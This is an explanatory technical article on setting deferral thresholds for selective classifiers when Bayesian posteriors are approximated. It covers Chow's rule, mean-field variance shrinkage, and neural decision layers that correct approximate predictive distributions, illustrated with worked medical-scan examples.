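# Setting Safe Deferral Thresholds with a Decision Layer Trained on Top of an Approximate Posterior

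## How a posterior becomes a decision to defer

Deferral means passing a case to a person or a stronger system instead of acting on a model's answer. For example, a program that reads medical scans can send a doubtful scan to a radiologist, and a small language model can send a hard question to a larger model. Researchers also call deferral selective classification, or classification with a "reject option", and the theory goes back to the 1950s. The hard part is choosing which cases to defer. A system that defers the wrong ones wastes the reviewer's time and leaves its own mistakes unreviewed.

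A model can attach a probability to each answer and defer when the chance of error is too high. Bayesian statistics offers a principled way to get these probabilities, but nobody can do the exact calculation for large models, and the usual approximations distort the result. One remedy is to keep the approximation and train a separate function, called a decision layer, to correct for the distortion. The layer takes the model's probabilities and returns "act" or "defer".

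### From data to a predicted error

A model has adjustable numbers, its parameters, and ordinary training settles on one setting of them. A Bayesian keeps many settings in play and gives each a weight. The weights start from a prior, which expresses how plausible each setting looked before any data came in. Bayes' rule then raises the weight of the settings that predicted the data well:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

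Here $\theta$ is a setting of the parameters and $D$ is the data. The left-hand side is the exact posterior, the distribution over parameters that follows from the prior and the data. To predict the outcome for a new input $x$, the model averages the predictions of all the settings, weighting each by the posterior. The resulting probabilities, $p(y \mid x, D)$ for each possible outcome $y$, are the predictive distribution.

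Suppose a model that labels scans has only two possible settings, A and B. They are equally plausible at the start, and the data are three times as probable under A as under B, so the exact posterior gives A a weight of 3/4 and B a weight of 1/4. For a new scan, the probability of "benign" is 90% under A and 50% under B. The weighted average is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.80, so the model answers "benign" with a predicted error of 20%. If the approximation keeps only A, the more probable setting, the answer for the same scan is still "benign", but the predicted error drops to 10% because the average no longer includes B's less certain prediction.

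With two settings, the denominator $p(D)$ is a sum of two terms. For a neural network, which has millions of parameters or more, the sum becomes an integral over every combination of their values. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, attribute the difficulty to this high dimensionality. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the posterior is also often multimodal. A multimodal posterior has several separate peaks, and a method that finds one can miss the others.

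Practitioners work with an approximate posterior, a tractable distribution that stands in for the exact one. Some draw a finite sample of parameter settings and average over those. Others use variational inference, which picks the closest match to the exact posterior from a simple family of distributions. Sampling now requires much less computation than it used to, and Sommer and Rügamer argue that it is ready to take over, though they note that its current uses typically involve only millions of parameters. Each method has characteristic errors, but according to Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami (2019), in *Correcting Predictions for Approximate Bayesian Inference*, practitioners almost universally substitute the approximation for the exact posterior and treat the resulting predictions as if they were the true ones.

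### Chow's rule

The standard rule for turning a predictive distribution into a deferral comes from C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, take as their starting point. Put all the consequences on one scale: an error costs 1, a correct answer costs 0, and deferring costs $r$. If the system acts, its best choice is the most probable label, and the predicted probability of error is whatever probability is left over:

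$$e(x) = 1 - \max_y\, p(y \mid x, D)$$

The expected loss from acting is $e(x) \times 1 + (1 - e(x)) \times 0 = e(x)$. The loss from deferring is $r$, whatever the truth is. Chow's rule minimizes expected loss by deferring when $e(x) > r$ and acting when $e(x) < r$; when the two are equal, either choice is optimal. The deferral threshold therefore equals the loss from deferring.

A deferral penalty of 5% means that one error is as bad as twenty deferrals. Somebody has to choose that figure, and it leaves out the chance that the person who receives the case is also wrong. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) mentions the alternative of scoring a deferral by how well the final decision turns out.

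The rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls, so an approximate posterior can be quite wrong about a case and still lead to the right decision. With two labels and a deferral cost of 20%, a label with a probability above 80% is good enough to act on, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that it makes no difference whether that probability is above 88% or above 96%.

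A wrong probability leads to a wrong decision when the predicted and true error rates fall on opposite sides of the deferral threshold. Suppose the deferral cost is 5%, meaning that deferring a case counts as 0.05 errors, and the model predicts a 2% error rate for a kind of case where the true rate is 8%. The system acts because 2% is below 5%. Over 1,000 such cases, it makes about 80 errors instead of the predicted 20. Deferring them all would have counted as 50 errors, so acting was worse by the equivalent of about 30 errors. No reviewer sees these cases, so the excess errors can go unnoticed until someone audits the cases on which the system acted.

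A decision to act can be correct even when the predicted error rate is wrong. If the threshold for deferring is a 5% chance of error, acting is correct in a case with a predicted error of 2% and a true error of 4%, because both are below the threshold. But 1,000 such cases would produce about 40 errors, twice as many as predicted.

"True error" here means the frequency of errors in the world, and even the exact posterior can get it wrong. If the model is wrong (misspecified), exact Bayesian inference will produce a faulty prediction. Simeone likewise notes that the Bayesian estimate of an agent's performance is reliable only if the assumed family of models and the prior are valid.

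### Coverage, calibration and ordering

Two numbers describe how a deferring system performs over many cases. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles itself. The accepted-case error rate, known in the technical literature as "selective risk", is the share of those cases it gets wrong. Each threshold gives one pair of numbers, and the full set of pairs forms the risk-coverage curve, which *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats as the complete performance profile of such a system.

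A hypothetical batch of 1,000 scans shows how the curve works. Some of the scans come from an older machine and are examples of the troublesome kind of case described above.

| Kind of scan | Cases | True error | Predicted error | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 500 | 1% | 1% | 5 |
| Ordinary | 200 | 3% | 3% | 6 |
| Older machine | 200 | 8% | 2% | 16 |
| Damaged | 100 | 30% | 30% | 30 |

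A system that ranks scans by their true error accepts the clear ones first, then the ordinary ones, then those from the older machine. A system that ranks them by the predicted error lets the older machine's scans in ahead of the ordinary ones. The two curves look like this:

| Coverage | Accepted-case error rate, true ranking | Accepted-case error rate, predicted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
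| 70% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 5.7% | 5.7% |

If the hospital limits errors on accepted cases to 2%, the system can handle 75% of the scans using the true ranking and about 58% using the predicted ranking.

Setting a limit like this avoids the need to choose a deferral cost, which can be awkward. Franc and colleagues compare three ways of stating the problem: fix the deferral cost, fix a limit on the accepted-case error rate and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise the error rate. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, a threshold on the true probability of error (more generally, on the expected loss), with a random choice for cases exactly at the threshold if necessary. The level of the threshold can differ a lot, however. Under a limit of 3%, the best system accepts the older machine's scans, each with an 8% chance of error, because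 the 500 clear scans lower the average. Chow's rule with a deferral cost of 5% would defer all the older machine's scans.

How well deferral works depends on the calibration and ordering of the predicted error. Calibration means that predicted errors match observed error rates, so about 2% of the cases with a predicted error of 2% should turn out wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the usual check to AI agents, sorting answers into bins by stated confidence and comparing the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. Ordering is how well a score ranks cases from least to most likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues call this "discrimination" and measure it as the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence.

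Neither property implies the other. Simeone gives the example of a predictor that ignores its input and always returns the overall frequencies, which for the batch of scans means a predicted error of 5.7% every time. This predictor is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between cases. The system defers every scan at a deferral cost of 5% and none at 6%. Simeone also explains that if the probabilities are calibrated, acting on them as they stand is the best policy, on average, among all policies that use only those probabilities. This guarantee can be weak when the probabilities carry little information.

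Now suppose instead that a model divides every true error by four, so the four kinds of scan get predicted errors of 0.25%, 0.75%, 2% and 7.5%. The model is badly calibrated, but it still ranks the scans correctly, and lowering the threshold from 5% to 1% restores the right decisions.

The older machine's scans are a worse problem, because their predicted error of 2% ranks them as safer than the ordinary scans when they are actually riskier. With a deferral cost of 5%, the right decisions for the batch (accept the clear and ordinary scans, defer the rest) have an expected cost of 26, from 11 errors and 300 deferrals. Chow's rule applied to the predicted errors costs 32. The best single threshold on those predictions accepts only the clear scans and costs 30. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows the same problem with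 two overlapping classes, where the estimated probabilities are too high for one class and too low for the other. No single threshold recovers the correct regions, so the paper uses a separate threshold for each class.

Even a score that ranked all 57 errors last would let the system handle only 94.3% of the scans without a mistake. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this perfect ordering as a benchmark and split the shortfall from it into parts. Some of the shortfall comes from unpredictability in the cases, which no score can remove.

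### Two places to make the correction

A wrong predicted error can be corrected by changing either the posterior or the decision rule that uses it. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues describe earlier work as changing the inference so that the approximation suits the decision. Their own method keeps the approximation and replaces the decision rule with a trained neural network.

For the scans, correcting the posterior would raise the older machine's predicted error from 2% to 8%, and Chow's rule would then defer those scans. The corrected probabilities would also help anyone who used them for another purpose. Correcting the rule instead would leave the predicted error at 2%. Given enough past cases with known outcomes, a decision layer could learn the odd-looking policy of acting at 1%, deferring at 2% and acting again at 3%. This policy reduces the cost to 26, which no single threshold can do.

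However, a decision layer that receives only the predicted error can't distinguish between scans with the same value. If the approximation had given the older machine's scans a predicted error of 1%, the same as the clear ones, the layer would have had to treat both kinds alike. Even when the layer defers the right scans, their predicted error is still wrong, and a radiologist who sees 2% on a deferred scan can't tell from that number why it was deferred.

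### What makes deferral a safeguard

Chow's rule is designed to lower expected cost, but people usually want deferral for protection. Fumera and colleagues describe the aim of rejection as guarding against excessive errors, so that the system reaches the accuracy its user requires. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) say a system should recognise when an input is outside its domain, such as a picture of an apple given to a bird classifier, and when its confidence is too low, such as on a blurry picture of a bird. To count as a safeguard, deferral should meet four requirements, which are this report's own framing and not a published standard.

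1. The accepted-case error rate stays under a stated limit.
2. The deferred cases are the riskier ones.
3. Both of these hold on unfamiliar inputs and in small groups.
4. Both survive deployment, where deferring changes what the system sees next.

A system can minimise cost and still exceed the error limit. Suppose reviewers become scarce and the deferral cost for the scans rises from 5% to 10%. Even with perfect probabilities, Chow's rule now accepts the older machine's scans. This still minimises cost, but it raises the error rate among accepted cases from 1.6% to 3.0%, above the 2% limit the hospital promised.

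The limit alone isn't enough either, because a very accurate model could satisfy it while deferring cases at random. Deferring a random 30% of the scans leaves the error rate among the rest at 5.7%. If the model later gets worse, the error rate on the accepted cases rises just as much as the model's overall error rate.

The limit applies to the average error rate, so a small group can have a much higher one. At 90% coverage, the error rate is 3.0% across all accepted scans but 8% among those from the older machine. If that machine serves a single rural clinic, the clinic's patients bear more than half of the expected errors in the accepted cases. Unfamiliar inputs can disrupt the ordering of cases as well as raise the average error rate. When Rabanser and Papernot tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted pictures, accuracy fell further below what a perfect ordering would have allowed,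 and deferral no longer isolated the easy inputs.

The textbook derivation breaks down in deployment. Simeone assumes an agent that acts once and cannot modify its environment, as does the arithmetic in this section. An AI agent on a long task acts many times, and each step shapes the input to the next. If it accepts twenty steps, each with an independent 2% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 33%, and at 8% per step it rises to 81%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore calls for measuring the whole trajectory as well as the final result. Deferral also affects which cases get labeled. If reviewers record the correct answer only for the cases they receive, the hospital will collect labels for damaged scans but not for the older machine's scans, which are accepted at a predicted error of 2%, and it will lack the labels that would expose the mistake.

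## What approximate inference gets wrong

In the batch of scans, the older machine's images had a predicted error of 2% and a true error of 8%. An approximate posterior can produce a gap like that even when the model itself is sound. The best-understood case is variational inference with the mean-field approximation, which treats a model's parameters as independent. A model with two parameters is enough to show the problem.

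### Why the parameter variances come out too small

When variational inference looks for the distribution $q$ closest to the exact posterior $p$, "closest" usually means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log q(\theta) - \log p(\theta \mid D)\right]$$

The average in KL(q||p) is over settings drawn from $q$. If $q$ gives real weight to settings that are almost impossible under $p$, $\log p$ is hugely negative at those settings and the divergence is large. Leaving out settings that are plausible under $p$ increases the divergence much less, because draws from $q$ rarely land there. Minimising KL(q||p) therefore favours a $q$ that concentrates on settings plausible under $p$, even if it misses some of them.

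The mean-field approximation makes this worse, but people accept it because storing correlations takes a lot of memory. For a network with a million parameters, a full covariance matrix has about half a trillion distinct entries, while a mean-field Gaussian needs two million numbers, a mean and a variance for each parameter.

If an exact posterior is Gaussian in two parameters, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, its density forms a long, narrow ridge. Raising both parameters by 1 from the peak leaves the density at 59% of its maximum, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 cuts it to less than 0.01%. A mean-field $q$ can't tilt to follow the ridge, so it assigns both moves the same density. It has to be narrow in every direction to avoid putting much probability where the exact posterior has almost none.

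For a Gaussian posterior, Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, give the best mean-field $q$ exactly. Its mean is the true mean, and each of its variances is 1 divided by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = 1 - 0.81 = 0.19$$

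Minimizing the KL divergence directly gives the same answer. If both variances equal $v$, the part of the divergence that depends on $v$ is $v/0.19 - \log v$, which is smallest at $v = 0.19$. The full divergence there is 0.83. Setting both variances to their true value of 1 would raise it to 3.43, so minimizing the divergence rules out the correct variances. The value 0.19 is also the variance one parameter would have if the other were known.

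Margossian and Saul prove that for every Gaussian posterior with correlations, a mean-field approximation underestimates at least one variance and never overestimates any. The size of the error depends on how uncertainty is measured. If every pair of parameters has a correlation of 0.9, then as the number of parameters grows, each estimated variance falls to a tenth of its true value, while the error in the entropy (a measure of overall spread) becomes negligible per parameter. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves that a mean-field approximation can match at most one of three standard measures of a posterior's uncertainty.

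The rule is less reliable outside the Gaussian case. On the non-Gaussian posteriors that Margossian and Saul tried, the variances shrank on average but not in every component. *A Mean Field Approach to Empirical Bayes Estimation in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Mukherjee, Sen and Sen, 2023) describes a class of large regression problems in which the mean-field variances are right on average, and calls the usual statement "folklore".

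### From parameters to predictions

A deferral threshold acts on predictions, and small parameter variances don't always make for overconfident predictions. Suppose the model gives each input $(x_1, x_2)$ the score $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, and the posterior mean of the parameters is (2, 0). The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) then both have a mean score $m$ of 2. The variance of the score is

$$s^2 = x_1^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta_1) + x_2^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\theta_2) + 2x_1x_2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

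Under the exact posterior, this variance is 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8 for the input (1, 1) and 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2 for (1, −1). The mean-field approximation has no covariance term, so it gives 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38 for both.

To turn scores into probabilities, suppose the label is "benign" whenever the score plus standard normal noise is above zero. The probability of "benign" is then given by the probit formula, $\Phi\left(m/\sqrt{1+s^2}\right)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability moves closer to 50% as the score becomes more uncertain.

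| Input | Score variance, exact | Score variance, mean-field | Predicted error, exact | Predicted error, mean-field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.8 | 0.38 | 18.1% | 4.4% |
| (1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.38 | 3.4% | 4.4% |

With a deferral cost of 5%, the exact posterior leads the system to defer the first input and accept the second, while the mean-field approximation leads it to accept both. If 18.1% is also the true error rate, accepting 1,000 cases like (1, 1) would produce 181 errors, whereas deferring them all would count as 50 errors. With a deferral cost of 4%, the approximation leads the system to defer both inputs, although the second doesn't need it. Because the mean-field predictions for the two inputs are identical, no threshold on the predicted error can separate them.

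This example is simplified. A real classifier's posterior would not be exactly Gaussian, and a correlation of 0.9 between just two parameters makes the effect unusually easy to see.

### Too cautious where the data are

Mean-field inference underestimates uncertainty for the input (1, 1), as it is usually said to do, but it can overestimate uncertainty for predictions on familiar inputs. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, June 2026) demonstrates this for linear regression, where the exact posterior has a closed form and allows a direct comparison. It proves that the mean-field predictive variance is at least as large as the exact one, on average over inputs distributed like the training inputs. The theorem assumes a prior with the same variance for every parameter and no correlations, a known noise level, and training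 inputs centred on zero. It covers the variance due to uncertain parameters and leaves out the noise in the outcomes.

When the training inputs vary a lot in some direction, they constrain the parameters tightly in that direction, so the exact posterior is narrowest there. Odgers and colleagues show that each mean-field variance is a weighted harmonic mean of the exact variances along the posterior's principal axes. In the two-parameter example, the exact variances are 1.9 along the ridge and 0.1 across it, and their harmonic mean is 0.19. A harmonic mean can't be smaller than the smallest value being averaged, so the approximation is too wide across the ridge, where the data were most informative.

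In a linear regression with such a prior, a posterior shaped like the example arises only if the training inputs varied mostly along the direction (1, −1), so (1, −1) is the familiar input. The approximation is therefore too cautious about (1, −1) and badly overconfident about the unfamiliar input, (1, 1). This is worse for a safeguard than the reverse, because routine cases go to reviewers while strange ones go through. Recalibrating on familiar cases would lower the predicted error for (1, 1) further.

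The proof has a neat twist. The gap between the two average predictive variances is

$$\text{mean-field} - \text{exact} = \frac{\sigma^2 \alpha}{N}\left(\mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma - \mathrm{Tr}\,S\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, $\alpha$ is 1 divided by the prior variance, $N$ is the number of training examples, and the two traces are the sums of the parameter variances under the exact posterior and the mean-field one. The second sum is never larger than the first, because mean-field variances shrink. So the shrinkage in the parameters is exactly what guarantees the excess in the predictions. The formula also implies that the excess fades once the data inform every direction well, and that it matters most for models with many parameters that the data barely constrain.

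Both statements can be true because they average over different inputs. Odgers and colleagues recover the usual result, that predictive variances are too small on average, when test inputs are equally likely to come from any direction. They also find that the ratio of mean-field to exact variance, averaged over the posterior's axes, is always exactly 1. In the example the ratios are 0.1 and 1.9. They say they are "unable to provide an intuitive explanation" for this. Because the average is fixed, a mean-field posterior that is overconfident along many axes must be heavily underconfident along the few that remain.

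In one extreme experiment, all the training inputs lie on a single diagonal line. The mean-field predictions are close to the exact ones when the model has 2 parameters, but with 1,024 they are nearly indistinguishable from the prior's, as if the model had seen no data. A single best-fitting parameter setting, which ignores uncertainty, scores much better on new inputs from the same line.

The effect also appears in less artificial problems. Odgers and colleagues fitted a wavy curve with 16 adjustable bumps and then with 1,024. The exact predictions barely changed, but the mean-field error bands widened in the region that contained the data. Two small neural networks, 16 and 512 units wide, showed the same widening, but this result is only suggestive because there was no exact posterior to compare it with.

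One common adjustment is to raise the posterior to a power:

$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \left[p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\right]^{1/T}$$

A "temperature" $T$ below 1 makes the posterior narrower, or "cold", and one above 1 makes it wider, or "warm". In the linear setting, changing the temperature leaves the mean alone and multiplies every mean-field variance by $T$. Odgers and colleagues looked for the temperature that brought the mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones on several standard regression datasets. For familiar inputs, it was always below 1. For inputs from a part of the range held out of training, it was always higher than for familiar inputs and often above 1. In the two-parameter example, the right temperature is about 0.53 for (1, −1) and 10 for (1, 1), so no single value can fix both.

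### Between clusters of data

An unfamiliar input can lie far outside the training data or in a gap within it. For example, a hospital might train a model on children and the elderly, then use it on a patient aged 40. A good model should be less certain in the gap than at its edges. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt et al., 2019) proves that some approximations can't do this.

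Their first theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged) and independent Gaussian distributions over the weights. It bounds the predictive variance between two inputs that lie on opposite sides of the origin, on a line through it. At any point between them that is closer to the origin than both, the variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. The same bound applies to lines that cross a coordinate plane at right angles. If the variance is 0.01 at each of two clusters, it can't exceed 0.02 in the middle, however wide the gap.

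A second theorem gives a tighter limit for Monte Carlo dropout, a method that makes predictions while randomly switching off units. As long as no inputs are switched off, the variance anywhere on a line segment is at most the larger of the variances at its ends.

Independence causes this problem too. The network's output is a weighted sum of its hidden units. When the output weights are independent, their contributions to the variance add up and can't cancel. Correlated weights can vary together so that their effects on the output cancel at the data but not in the gap. The theorems depend only on the family of distributions, so a better optimiser or a different prior can't help.

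Foong and colleagues checked that the exact posterior doesn't have the same fault. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method whose draws converge on the exact posterior if it runs long enough, and the infinite-width limit of the network, where exact inference is possible. Both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters of data than at them, whereas with mean-field and dropout inference the uncertainty was no higher there.

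The theorems do not apply to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues prove that with two or more hidden layers, both families contain distributions whose mean and variance functions come as close as desired to any continuous ones. But training may not find those distributions. In networks of increasing depth, the standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them, the same pattern that Odgers and colleagues later derived for linear regression. When Foong and colleagues started the optimisation from a solution that already had the right shape, training destroyed that shape, so the KL objective is at least part of the cause.

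They also tested whether the resulting uncertainty helped in choosing cases, using active learning, a task closely related to deferral in which the system requests labels for the inputs it is least certain about. On a dataset of 11,934 measurements from ship engines, each model started with 5 labelled points and chose 50 more. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. Exact inference in the infinitely wide network had an error of 0.04 when points were chosen by uncertainty and 0.12 when they were chosen at random. For the mean-field network with one hidden layer, the errors were 0.94 by uncertainty and 0.15 at random. It had selected no points from whole clusters in the middle of the data and oversampled those at the edges. With four hidden layers, choosing by uncertainty was no better than choosing at random (0.31 against 0.32).

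*Liberty or Depth* (2020) disputes that the problem applies to large models. It argues that the mean-field approximation becomes less restrictive with depth, and that the evidence against it comes mostly from shallow networks. Foong and colleagues reply that *Liberty or Depth* relies on classification benchmarks and distances between distributions over weights, while they compare predictions with those of the exact posterior. The comparison of predictions is what matters for deferral, but it is feasible only on small problems, so the dispute over large networks is unresolved.

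Ordinary test sets can also hide failures in the gaps between training data. In the companion paper *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) sorted standard datasets by one input variable at a time and held out the middle third for testing. Mean-field inference had been among the best methods on the usual random splits, but it failed catastrophically on these gap splits for two of the datasets. A hospital that tested its system on a random sample of past scans could miss the same fault.

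### Other approximations

The Laplace approximation, an alternative to mean-field inference, trains a network normally and then centers a Gaussian on the trained weights, using the posterior's curvature there to set the width. Foong and colleagues found that a version that also treats the network as linear near those weights avoided the catastrophic failures on the gap splits. With a full covariance matrix, however, the required computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters.

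SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) saves the network's weights at intervals near the end of training and fits a Gaussian to them. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different starting points and averages their predictions, so its approximate posterior is a few isolated points. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) counts ensembles as Bayesian, though the method doesn't guarantee that the members end up on different peaks of the posterior.

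IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton) is an optimiser that learns a mean and a variance for every weight during training. Its posterior is still mean-field, but Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, trained language models with up to 773 million parameters at nearly the same cost as the standard optimiser. They also compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories:

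| Method | What stands in for the posterior | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | One point | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Laplace (last layer only) | Gaussian fitted around one point | 91.5% | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Random on/off switches | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| SWAG | Gaussian fitted to the end of training | 92.5% | 0.230 | 0.024 |
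| IVON | A mean and variance per weight | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble | Five points | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |

Lower values are better in the last two columns. Log loss penalises confident mistakes heavily, and calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The ensemble has the best accuracy and log loss, but dropout and IVON are better calibrated. Shen and colleagues report that IVON handles uncertainty between clusters well, which suggests that a mean-field posterior for a deep network need not fail as badly as those in the earlier experiments.

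*Benchmarking Bayesian neural networks and evaluation metrics for regression tasks* (2022) measures how close approximate methods come to the exact posterior, using HMC as the reference. It finds that deep ensembles come closest, while SWAG tends to underestimate uncertainty. One likely explanation is that ensembles can reach several peaks of the posterior. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) built small networks whose exact predictive distribution they could write down. They found parameter settings that fit the training data equally well but made clearly different predictions for new inputs. An approximation centred on one such setting misses that disagreement. Describing the posterior around each ensemble member seems to matter less. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) finds that large ensembles of ordinary networks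 match or outperform ensembles of Bayesian networks on data similar to the training data.

Even with a good approximate posterior, the system has to average predictions over it. Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), who use IVON for models that handle both images and text, treat this averaging as a second layer of approximation in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*. Each draw from the posterior requires another full run of the network, so in practice systems use only a few draws, which can be worse than using the posterior mean alone. With the error rate on accepted cases limited to 1%, a small network on CIFAR-10 could handle 26.6% of the images (its coverage) using only the posterior mean. Coverage fell to 22.6% with two draws and was 25.2% with four. For a larger network on the harder CIFAR-100, coverage rose from 52.8% with the posterior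 mean to 54.2% with two draws and 56.0% with four.

### Approximation error and misspecification

So far the exact posterior has served as the standard of comparison, but in a misspecified model more data can make it "confidently wrong", in Fisher and Marzouk's phrase, as the posterior settles on predictions away from the truth. The total error in a predicted error rate therefore has two parts:

$$\text{true} - \text{approximate} = \underbrace{(\text{true} - \text{exact})}_{\text{misspecification}} + \underbrace{(\text{exact} - \text{approximate})}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

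Held-out labels show only the sum, which is 8% − 2% = 6 percentage points for the older machine's scans. Better inference would solve the problem if the exact posterior would have predicted 8%, change nothing if it would also have predicted 2%, and move the prediction further from the truth if it would have predicted 1%. Held-out labels can't distinguish these three cases.

Separating the two parts requires computing something close to the exact posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) did this for modern image classifiers in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, running HMC on 512 specialised processors. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. On clean test images, HMC beat every alternative they tried, including an ensemble of 50 networks, in accuracy and log loss. On corrupted images it did worst,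 and at high levels of corruption even a single ordinary network did better. HMC had very little approximation error, so that error can't explain its poor results on corrupted images. The methods that needed less computation were more robust because they departed from the exact posterior.

The debate over cold posteriors involves the same ambiguity. In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks predict better at temperatures below 1. As *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* explains, a temperature of 1 should be right if the model is well specified and the inference is exact, so the finding suggested misspecification. Izmailov and colleagues attribute most of the effect to data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images), and the effect disappeared when they turned augmentation off. *On Cold Posteriors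 of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that misspecification produces the effect only when the posterior underfits the data. Odgers and colleagues then produced the effect in a correctly specified model, where the mean-field approximation alone caused it. A practitioner who finds that cooling helps can therefore conclude that the uncertainty was too large on the test data, but can't tell from that result what made it too large.

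A decision layer makes this diagnosis unnecessary because it learns from the total error, whatever the cause. This works for cases like those it trained on. HMC's fall from best to worst shows how much the error from misspecification can change when the images change, and a layer trained on clean images would keep applying the correction it learned from them.

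## A neural network that replaces the Bayes decision rule

Kuśmierczyk and colleagues built a decision layer for regression models, which predict a number instead of a label. The layer takes an approximate predictive distribution and returns the number the system should commit to. It never defers, but the same method can produce a layer that does. The experiments also give some idea of which errors a layer can correct.

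### The rule that the network replaces

The best number to commit to depends on the loss, the function that scores mistakes. Under squared loss, it is the mean of the predictive distribution. The tilted loss charges different rates for guessing too low and too high:

$$\ell_t(y, h) = \begin{cases} t\,|y-h| & \text{if } y \ge h \\ (1-t)\,|y-h| & \text{if } y < h \end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is the decision and $y$ is the outcome. With $t = 0.8$, the loss for guessing too low is four times the loss for guessing too high by the same amount. The best decision is then the 80% quantile, the value that the outcome has an 80% chance of falling below.

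These rules are optimal only for the exact predictive distribution. Suppose that distribution is normal with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the approximation has the right mean but a standard deviation of 1. The 80% quantile should be 11.7, but the approximation puts it at 10.8, and the outcome has only a 66% chance of falling below that. Under squared loss, the same approximation still gives the optimal decision, because both distributions have a mean of 10. Plummer (2026) points out in *Decision-Sufficient Posterior Approximation* that squared-error decisions depend only on the posterior mean, while decisions under other losses also depend on the shape of the distribution.

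In this example, using the approximation's 95% quantile instead of its 80% quantile would give the right answer. This correction works for every case only if the approximation is always wrong in the same way. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues wanted a more flexible correction, so they used a neural network.

### Training the network

The procedure has five steps:

1. Fit the Bayesian model with any approximate method.
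2. For each training case, draw 1,000 outcomes from the approximate predictive distribution. Each draw takes a parameter setting from the approximate posterior and simulates an outcome from it.
3. Summarise the 1,000 outcomes by 20 evenly spaced quantiles.
4. Feed the 20 numbers into a small network with three hidden layers of 20, 20 and 10 units, which outputs the decision.
5. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the observed outcomes, with a penalty for straying from the decision that the standard rule gives.

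The network has only 1,061 trainable parameters. Its inputs are the quantiles, not the original input or the model's parameters. If the loss changes, only the network needs retraining, not the posterior.

Up to constants, the quantity to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell(y_n, h_n) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{(h_n-\mu_n)^2}{2\sigma_n^2}, \qquad h_n = f(q_n, \omega)$$

where $q_n$ is the set of quantiles for case $n$ and $\omega$ is the network's weights. The first term is the average loss on the data. The second pulls each decision towards an anchor $\mu_n$, and $\sigma_n$ sets how far the decision can move before the penalty becomes large. In the simple version, the anchor is the decision that would be optimal if the approximation were exact, and every $\sigma_n$ is 1. When $\lambda$ is zero, the network fits the data however it can. When $\lambda$ is very large, it reproduces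 the standard rule.

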